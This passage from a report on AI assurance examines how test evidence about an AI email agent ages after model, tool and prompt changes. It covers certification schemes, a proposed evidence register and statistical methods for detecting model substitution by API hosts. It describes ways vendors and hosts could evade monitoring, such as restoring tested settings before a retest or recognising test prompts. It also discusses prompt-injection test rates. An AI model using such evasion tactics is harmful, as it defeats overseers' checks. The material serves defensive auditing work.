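The developer therefore doesn't have the final say, unlike a provider under FedRAMP. But the authority works from the developer's account, and the rules are written on the assumption that it has "an appropriate level of trust in the developer and in any developer-supplied evidence". It can correct a developer who calls a major change minor, but it is much less likely to catch one who leaves the change out. Japan's certification body, IPA, describes maintenance as a process for changes that developers claim "on their own responsibility" have not reduced assurance.

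CCDB distinguishes a change's effect on the product from its effect on assurance. Rewriting half of the email agent's code might leave every test result valid, while adding a single line that exempts calendar invitations from approval would invalidate the approval test. The number of altered lines is a poor measure of how serious a change is, and a bug fix can be minor or major.

Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. The 2024 rules keep this principle, according to their Japanese translation, CCDB's *保証継続* (2024). They also allow minor changes until the original certificate expires, whereas the 2021 rules generally allowed them for two years. Sweden's procedure follows the same rules, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). In Japan, IPA tells developers who have made repeated changes to compare the product with both the originally certified version and the previous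 one.

Evidence can also become outdated when the product stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. The Common Criteria have a separate process for this, re-assessment, in which the laboratory updates its analysis of weaknesses and may try new attacks. Extending a certificate to a new version does not include re-assessment. The email agent's claim about injected instructions would need it most.

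The rules on publishing a re-assessment are also useful for AI agents. If the product does worse than before, the certificate's owner can publish the result and keep the certificate, with the lower level of resistance on public record. If the owner keeps the result private, the authority archives the certificate. An owner therefore can't hide a bad result and keep advertising the certificate, although it can avoid getting a bad result by never asking for a re-assessment.

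### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

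Article 43 does not require a new assessment when a system that continues to learn after sale changes in ways the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, the job-applicant version of the email agent, which would be high-risk, might learn from recruiters' corrections. If its vendor described this learning and its limits at the first assessment, changes within those limits would not require a second one.

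A plan submitted in advance is a sensible way to handle predictable changes because the provider has to commit before it knows which change it will want to make. The plan's value depends on how specific it is. An assessor can check a commitment such as "We may replace the model with a newer one that follows fewer than 1% of injected instructions in 773 new trials." But "We may update the model to improve performance" would cover almost any change, and an authority might reasonably refuse to treat it as a plan.

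Providers that assess themselves also decide whether a modification is substantial. If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The provider must also report any such change that it learns of but did not plan, which should include changes made by suppliers. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it.

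### The SOC 2 bridge letter

A SOC 2 report covers a period that has already ended. If that period ends in December and a customer asks the email vendor for evidence in March, the vendor can send a bridge letter, also called a gap letter. In it, management states that the controls have not materially changed since the period ended, or describes the changes it knows about. Bridge letters customarily cover about three months.

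The letter is a self-declaration because the vendor writes it and the accountant doesn't examine it. However, customers often receive it with an independent report and may give both the same weight. If a relevant change happens every two months on average, there is only a 22% chance of three months without one. A letter reporting no *material* changes may still be accurate, but only because management decided that the changes it knew about were not material.

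The table compares who makes this decision in each case.

| Arrangement | Who decides that a change is minor | What happens after a minor change |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | The provider | No notification, or one after the change |
| Common Criteria | The national authority, from the developer's analysis | The certificate also covers the new version |
| AI Act, internal control | The provider | No new assessment |
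| AI Act, notified body | The notified body, once the provider reports the change | At most a supplement to the certificate |
| SOC 2 bridge letter | The vendor's management | A mention in the letter, or nothing |

In three of the five cases, the assessed party decides whether its own earlier evidence is still valid. In the other two, someone else decides, using a description the assessed party supplies.

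### The Evidence Validity Register

Srivastava's proposed Evidence Validity Register, which records test results, covers ageing evidence in more detail than these schemes. Each record lists the exact configuration tested (the "configuration pins"), the components the result depends on, a review deadline, an optional expiry date, the events that invalidate the result, and the work needed to make it valid again.

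The email vendor's test with injected instructions might have this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration pins | Exact versions of the model, prompt, tools, data sources and memory settings on 3 March |
| Critical dependencies | Model, prompt |
| Relevant dependencies | Tools, data sources, memory |
| Review by | 1 June |
| Expires | 1 September |
| Other triggers | A successful attack on any customer, or a new type of injection |
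| Work needed | 773 trials with new attacks, with no more than three failures |

A customer's permission to use the agent can't outlast the evidence it depends on, so a permission based on this record would have to end by 1 September. Srivastava also suggests maximum periods for permissions, from 90 days for the most serious risks to a year for the least serious, but these are illustrative defaults that aren't derived from data.

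When something changes, the effect on a record depends on the size of the change and on how important the component is to the evidence:

| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until someone repeats the test, but an existing permission may rely on it until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again.

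Srivastava applies the table to four changes in the invented refund agent, which has four evidence records. Ten of the 16 combinations of change and record require no action. The worst case is a major change of model, which invalidates one record, requires retesting for another and review for a third, and leaves the fourth unaffected. The savings could be large for a vendor that releases often, but only if the list of dependencies is correct.

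### Three changes to the email agent

Suppose independent tests have supported all five of the email vendor's claims, and the vendor then makes three changes: a major change (replacing the model with the developer's next generation), a minor change (adding a file-sharing tool) and a patch (editing one sentence of the prompt). The results below also depend on assumptions about which parts of the system each piece of evidence relies on. For example, the log comparison depends critically on the tools, because a new tool might bypass the logger, but not on the model.

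| Evidence | Model replaced (major) | Tool added (minor) | Prompt edited (patch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced calls to an unlisted tool | No effect | Retest | No effect |
| Internet test from the sandbox | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Approval test, including salespeople | Retest | Retest | No effect |
| Comparison of log and sent mail | No effect | Retest | No effect |
| Injected instructions | Invalid | Review | Review |

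The new model invalidates the evidence about injected instructions. The approval test needs repeating because salespeople may find the new model's messages more convincing. Tests of the sandbox, logger and tool restrictions remain valid because those controls work the same way whichever model is running.

The new tool requires more work, though the vendor may think of it as a smaller change. It also exposes a limitation of the register, which marks the forced-call test for retesting even though no test is needed to show that an agent with seven tools doesn't have "only six". The vendor has to write a new claim, which fits Srivastava's principle that every intervention is a new claim.

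The prompt edit gets only a review, which is adequate if the vendor corrected a spelling mistake. But the edit might instead tell the agent to act on requests from known customers without asking the salesperson. A reviewer can see that this is risky but can't tell from reading the prompt whether the agent now follows 0.3% or 3% of injected instructions. Since the vendor can automate the injection test, it would be safer to repeat it after every edit that changes the prompt's meaning.

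### Dependencies nobody declared

The register tracks only the dependencies that somebody has listed. Suppose the customer's mail provider removes hidden text from incoming emails before the agent reads them. The injection test result depended on this filter, but nobody noticed, so the filter isn't listed. If the provider drops it, the register will show no effect, even though attackers can now use hidden text against the agent.

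Srivastava calls an undeclared dependency a defect of the record. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires the evidence to be retested. This safeguard no longer applies once the record lists a single dependency, so a vendor that declares only a peripheral dependency on hosting would face fewer retests than one that declares nothing. The standard list of components omits hosting, which the email agent's sandbox depends on, so the vendor would have to add it.

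A better default would be to treat every component as relevant unless the vendor explains in writing why it isn't. This would cause some unnecessary retests, but a careless omission would lead to extra work instead of a false result. The assessor could also repeat a few randomly chosen tests after changes marked "no effect", since a shift in the results would mean the list of relevant components is incomplete.

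### Many small changes

Srivastava acknowledges that the register does not model how patches accumulate, and suggests that each organisation set a cumulative limit. Suppose the email agent initially follows 0.3% of injected instructions, and each small prompt edit raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. After eight edits the rate is 1.1%, above the vendor's claim of 1%, even though each edit was small enough to count as a patch.

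Testing each version against the previous one would hardly help. An assessor would need about 55,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 1,700 of each to detect the whole rise from 0.3% to 1.1%. IPA's instruction to compare a product with the originally certified version is therefore useful for agents too. The assessor could require this comparison after, say, every five patches to a critical component, or every three months if that comes first.

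### Who decides how big a change is?

The vendor's own staff classify the size of a change on a form before the impact table is applied, and the vendor has an obvious interest in a small one. If the new file-sharing tool is classified as a minor change, three pieces of evidence need retesting, and the customer can keep using the agent in the meantime. If it is classified as major, the same three pieces become invalid and three claims are unresolved again. The customer would then have to stop using the agent or restrict it, and the vendor may lose revenue.

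A vendor can understate a change without lying, because developers who have worked on a feature for weeks may sincerely see it as a small extension. A vendor can also divide a large change into small ones by installing a tool switched off, widening its permissions a week later, and then switching it on.

The customer or assessor can limit this discretion by agreeing on sizes before anyone proposes a change. For the email agent, the contract might include these rules:

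- Any tool that can send data outside the company is a major change, even while it is switched off.
- A different model, or a different version of the same model, is a major change.
- A prompt edit is a patch only if it corrects spelling or formatting.
- If the rules don't settle the size, the assessor decides.

These rules will sometimes be too strict. A new version of the same model may behave almost identically, and the vendor will have paid for a retest that found nothing. But the cost is predictable, so the vendor can plan releases around it. The rules can't help with changes that the vendor doesn't report or doesn't know about. Those changes require separate methods of detection.

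### Untested proposals

Nobody has shown that the register works in practice. Srivastava's public software package doesn't include it. A demonstration script applies the impact table to the refund agent, but Srivastava reconstructed the dependencies in that example to produce the published results. The script can therefore confirm the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the table predicts which evidence a change will invalidate. Srivastava also lists the cost of maintaining the records as unknown.

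Researchers could test the table by taking an agent with 30 past versions, declaring the dependencies without looking at later results, and running the same tests on every version. The table would be too lenient if results often changed after the register predicted "no effect", and too strict if they rarely changed after it predicted "invalid". Until somebody does this, an assessor can use the register to organise questions about change, but should not treat "no effect" as a finding.

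### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and the conditions under which they remain valid, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They warn that an accurate conclusion about a frontier system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They would combine periodic assessment of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major events such as a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of fast-changing things such as configuration.

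Both proposals tie evidence to the system that produced it, but they start from different questions. With the register, somebody has to decide how large a change is and how much the evidence depends on the component. With a validity condition, somebody has to decide only whether a stated fact is still true. For the email agent, the assessor might write:

1. The agent can call the same six tools, with the same permissions.
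2. The sandbox's network rules are identical to those in the test.
3. Every route by which the agent can send data outside the company passes through the approval step.
4. Every tool call passes through the version of the logger that the assessor tested.
5. The model, prompt, data sources and memory settings are the versions listed in the report.

If condition 5 fails, the finding about injected instructions lapses, even if the vendor considers the new model only a small improvement. Because validity conditions remove much of the vendor's discretion, they are probably the better choice for the few facts on which a serious risk depends. They are also easier to put in a contract.

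It is difficult to choose conditions that are neither too strict nor too loose. If condition 4 required the whole product to remain identical, every spelling correction would invalidate the finding, and customers would soon ignore the notices. If it said "no material change to logging", the vendor would again decide what is material. Srivastava's graded responses are more practical for the many dependencies that are less serious, where a quick review is often enough.

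A lapsed finding also needs a consequence. Srivastava's register shows that a decision is needed but leaves it to the person responsible. That person may hesitate to switch off an agent that 50 salespeople depend on, and the lapsed evidence could then stay in use for months. The contract can prevent this by naming a fallback. For example, if the finding about approval lapses, the email agent could continue to draft messages but not send them until someone repeats the test.

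## How can an assessor find out that the system has changed?

A contract can state exactly which changes end a finding about the email agent, but those terms offer protection only if someone notices the changes. An assessor can wait for the vendor to report a change, subscribe to a feed of the vendor's security data, compare the running configuration with the tested one, or keep testing the agent from outside.

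| Route | Changes it can detect | Typical delay | What depends on the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Those the vendor knows about and considers reportable | Days or weeks | Everything |
| Evidence feed | Those in the systems the feed reads | Up to a week | The choice of systems and the program that reads them |
| Configuration comparison | Any edit to a listed file or setting | About a day | Access to the settings in use |
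| Outside testing | Those that alter the agent's behaviour in the test | Half the interval between tests, or more | Little, unless the vendor can recognise or prepare for the tests |

### What notification misses

Notification takes the least effort of these methods and is the only one that can warn a customer before a change. Its main weakness is that silence is ambiguous. If the email vendor reports nothing in May, it may have changed nothing or made a change without reporting it.

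A contract can remove the ambiguity by requiring the vendor to send a dated statement every month, listing all changes, including its suppliers', or confirming that it knows of none. If the statement is more than, say, five days late, the agent could be allowed to draft messages but not send them. The vendor then loses something by staying silent, and if it falsely reports no changes, the customer has a specific statement to rely on in a dispute.

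Even an honest vendor can report only the changes it knows about. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, and went undetected for weeks. A vendor that used the model during those weeks would not have known there was a change to report.

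Suppliers may also refuse to explain what they changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) contacted several companies that host models about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The email vendor therefore needs its supply contracts to require notice of changes, but a small company may not be able to negotiate this.

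### Repeated validation under FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP launched a new certification route called 20x in March 2025. The older route relies on annual assessments and security plans that often exceed 800 pages. Under 20x, the provider shows that it meets a set of measurable security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and keeps checking that it still meets them. For each indicator, FedRAMP asks the provider to record which resources it will check, how often, and with which automated and manual processes. The provider must supply its evidence in a machine-readable form, so that a program can compare this week's results with last week's.

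FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* sets the timetable for the pilot. Providers must complete automated checks at least every seven days or every three days, depending on certification level, and manual checks at least every three months. They must treat any problem they find, including a failure of the checking process itself, as a security vulnerability.

An independent assessor, or FedRAMP itself, examines the checking process. The assessor has to establish whether the checks are effective and complete, and whether they cover every resource on the provider's list. Assessors may not rely on screenshots or exported settings, except to judge the process that produces them. Under this rule, the email vendor's nightly configuration export wouldn't count as evidence of its six tools, but an assessor could examine the program that generates it.

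FedRAMP began with the claim that automated checks could do most of the security assessment of a simple cloud service, and designed its first pilot to test that claim on low-impact systems. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the second pilot required providers to automate the validation of at least 70% of the indicators.

The results so far mostly cover what helps providers take part. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* reports that engineering and product teams led the most successful participants. The audit firm Schellman considers machine-readable documentation the biggest bottleneck for most providers converting from the older route. FedRAMP does not appear to have published how many harmful changes the checks caught or missed, or how often they raised false alarms. Assessors could measure this by making known, harmless changes to a provider's test system and timing how long the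 feed takes to report them.

### Why a live feed is still the vendor's evidence

A vendor can produce such a feed with a connector, a program that reads settings from its cloud account and sends them to a customer. The assessor then sees yesterday's settings instead of last March's. But the vendor installs the connector, decides which accounts it can read, and can alter both the settings and the program. If the email agent also runs in a second account that the connector can't read, the feed will still show six tools even if the vendor adds more there.

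The feed is therefore more current than a document but no more independent of the provider. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale, records that the provider controls get grade 1 however often they arrive.

A feed of settings makes some lies harder for a vendor to sustain than a document does, because the vendor would need a program that keeps sending invented settings. The engineer asked to write that program may refuse or report it. The assessor can get stronger evidence by reading the settings through its own read-only account and by using systems the customer controls, such as the customer's identity provider.

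### Comparing the running configuration with the tested one

The assessor computes a hash of each part of the tested system: the prompt, each tool definition, the permissions, the approval rules and the network rules. A program later recomputes the hashes from the settings in use and compares them with the originals. Because each part has its own hash, the assessor can tell which part changed and which findings depend on it. The program should put the settings in a standard order and leave out timestamps before hashing, or harmless differences will trigger alarms.

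Simpler comparisons can miss most changes. A check of length alone would have missed 294 of the 298 changed web pages in the register that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, because their length had stayed the same. It could also miss a change to an agent's settings, since switching approval from "all" to "off" leaves the length the same.

Many of the changes to those pages may have been trivial, such as a new date in the same format. A hash would detect those too, so somebody would have to sort them from the serious ones.

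The hash must also come from the settings in use. If the vendor computes it, the vendor can keep sending the one from March. Hardware attestation while the agent is running can prevent this, but only for what the hardware measures. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. Its name and version did not reveal this, and attestation of the package alone would not have either. The assessor needs a hash of the rules the program loaded, or a test message that one of those rules should block.

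For a rented model, the vendor's settings usually contain only the model's name, so the hash of those settings stays the same if the host starts serving a different model under that name.

### How late a retest finds a change

An assessor can use outside tests to find changes that nobody recorded, but may find them late. Suppose the assessor retests the agent every 13 weeks and a change is equally likely on any day. If the retest is certain to detect the change, the average delay is half the interval, or about six and a half weeks.

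If each retest detects the change only with probability *s*, independently of the others, and the interval is *T*, then

average delay = *T* × (1/*s* − 1/2).

On average, the first retest comes half an interval after the change, and each retest that misses the change adds a full interval to the delay. If retests are quarterly and each has a 50% chance of detecting the change, the average delay is 19.5 weeks. Retests that don't exercise the changed part will never detect the change. For instance, AIUC-1's quarterly retests couldn't reveal a weakened approval step if nobody had included that step in the assessment.

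A vendor that knows the date of a retest can also restore the tested settings the day before. The assessor can prevent this by testing on a random, unannounced day in each quarter. Two tests may then fall almost six months apart, and the average delay between a change and the next test rises by about a week, to about seven and a half weeks. The longer delay is worth accepting because the vendor can't prepare for the test.

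Small, frequent tests shorten the delay much more. Every week, a program could have the email agent try to send a harmless, marked calendar invitation to an outside mailbox, and nobody would approve it. If the approval step stopped covering invitations, the next one would arrive in the mailbox, and the assessor would find out three and a half days after the change on average.

### Detecting a different model behind the same name

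The company that hosts the email vendor's model could replace it with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* explains why a customer who sees only the returned text would struggle to notice. The host can recognise well-known test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or send only some requests to the substitute.

A dishonest host can also serve a compressed version of the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test (2025)* notes that fingerprinting, which identifies a model by patterns in its answers, fails to detect this. The paper's test uses ordinary questions and sends each one only once, so the host has less chance of recognising the test.

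Later studies made continuous monitoring cheap. Some hosts return the probabilities of several possible next words along with the answer. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (addresses where a host offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They compared the average probabilities in one group of 24 responses with those in the next 24. At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

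Researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a vendor's model would have about a one in five chance of changing detectably in any quarter. But nobody could confirm the 37 changes, and some may have involved only the host's hardware or software. The method also needs hosts to return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter did so.

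In their 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues removed this requirement with a method called B3IT. It relies on short prompts for which two different first words are almost equally likely. With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, sometimes one word appears and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of them disappear. B3IT works in three steps:

1. The assessor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produced different answers.
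2. It sends each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each word appears.
3. Later, it sends five of the prompts three times each and compares the answers with the record.

B3IT scored 0.9 when tested on small open models that the researchers had altered in known ways. On this scale, 0.5 is random guessing and 1 means perfectly separating changed from unchanged models. Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost.

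The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study, but the numbers are small and the two studies covered different endpoints. B3IT also doesn't work on every endpoint, as a search of 131 found usable prompts on only 73% to 78% of them.

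An assessor who checks every day also has to avoid the false alarms caused by repeatedly checking the results of an ordinary statistical test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity (2026)* describes a monitor that accumulates evidence in a form designed for continuous checking, so the assessor can stop at any time.

Partial substitution is harder to detect because most answers still come from the right model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 200 ordinary requests. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own machine and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which can make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the auditor first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and raises an alarm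 if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits at each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The table shows detection rates for some substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, with answers of ordinary length.

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
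|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows both show the previous release of the advertised model, served by two different hosts. Sending 400 requests instead of 200 did not help with the developer's version. Two older methods, including the rank-based test from 2025, detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tested on. But Mei and colleagues adapted those methods themselves and calibrated them for a wide range of honest settings, so the comparison may favour the new test. They also constructed the substitutions themselves, mixing real answers from the substitute with answers they generated from the advertised model, and did not find a host that was substituting models.

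The test requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't be used on closed models. The assessor also can't run it through the email agent, because the vendor's prompt changes the answers. The test raised an alarm in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of longer ones at an endpoint whose host openly adds a prompt. The assessor would therefore need direct access to the vendor's account with the host. If the vendor runs the test instead, the result is self-supplied evidence.

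An alarm should lead to a retest, because false alarms are likely over repeated audits. With a 6.9% false alarm rate, 12 independent monthly audits have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models (2026)*, a study of unofficial resellers of model access, calls a seller's claim deceptive only if the fingerprint matches another specific model. A customer should want similar evidence before accusing a vendor of fraud.

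### From a changed tool to a new conclusion

Suppose an assessor finishes examining the email agent in March. In May, the vendor changes the calendar tool so that it emails an invitation to every guest. The four methods could work together like this:

1. In March, the assessor reads the settings in use through its own account and stores a hash of each part. It also collects reference answers from the model and lists which findings depend on which parts.
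2. Every night, a program compares the hashes and probes the model. Every week, it tries to send an unapproved invitation. The vendor sends its monthly statements, and the assessor retests the agent on a random day each quarter.
3. On 12 May, the vendor changes the calendar tool's definition. The hash no longer matches that night, although the vendor's next statement isn't due until June.
4. The next morning, the findings about approval and logging lapse. The customer limits the agent to drafting, and the vendor has two days to explain the change.
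5. The assessor tries the new tool in a test installation. If an unapproved invitation reaches an outside mailbox, the assessor withdraws the approval finding. The customer then searches its mail provider's records for invitations sent since 12 May.
6. If the invitation waits for approval, the assessor repeats the approval and logging tests and reviews the evidence about injected instructions. If the findings still hold, it stores the new hash and renews them with a new date.

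If the vendor had changed the tool's code but not its definition, the hash would still have matched. The weekly invitation would probably have revealed this change. A change that no weekly test covers might go undetected until the quarterly retest, or longer.

### Who pays, and what would still go unnoticed

Running the automated checks costs little compared with resolving the alarms they raise. If the nightly comparison raises two alarms a month and each takes three hours to resolve, the assessor spends 72 hours a year on them. Customers of the same vendor could share one assessor and split the cost of resolving alarms and running outside tests.

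It seems fair for the vendor to pay for retests that its changes require, since it decides how often to release. But if it has to pay for a retest each time it reports a change, it has a reason not to report changes. A fixed annual fee that covers a reasonable number of retests avoids this problem. The contract can also add a charge for any change the assessor finds before the vendor reports it.

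Some changes would escape all four methods. An employee could switch off approval for an hour and restore it before the nightly comparison. A host could recognise the assessor's prompts and keep the old model running just to answer them.

The salespeople might also start approving messages without reading them. No hash would change, and the approval software would still hold every message until somebody clicked to approve it. The assessor would find out only by putting harmful messages in the salespeople's queue again.
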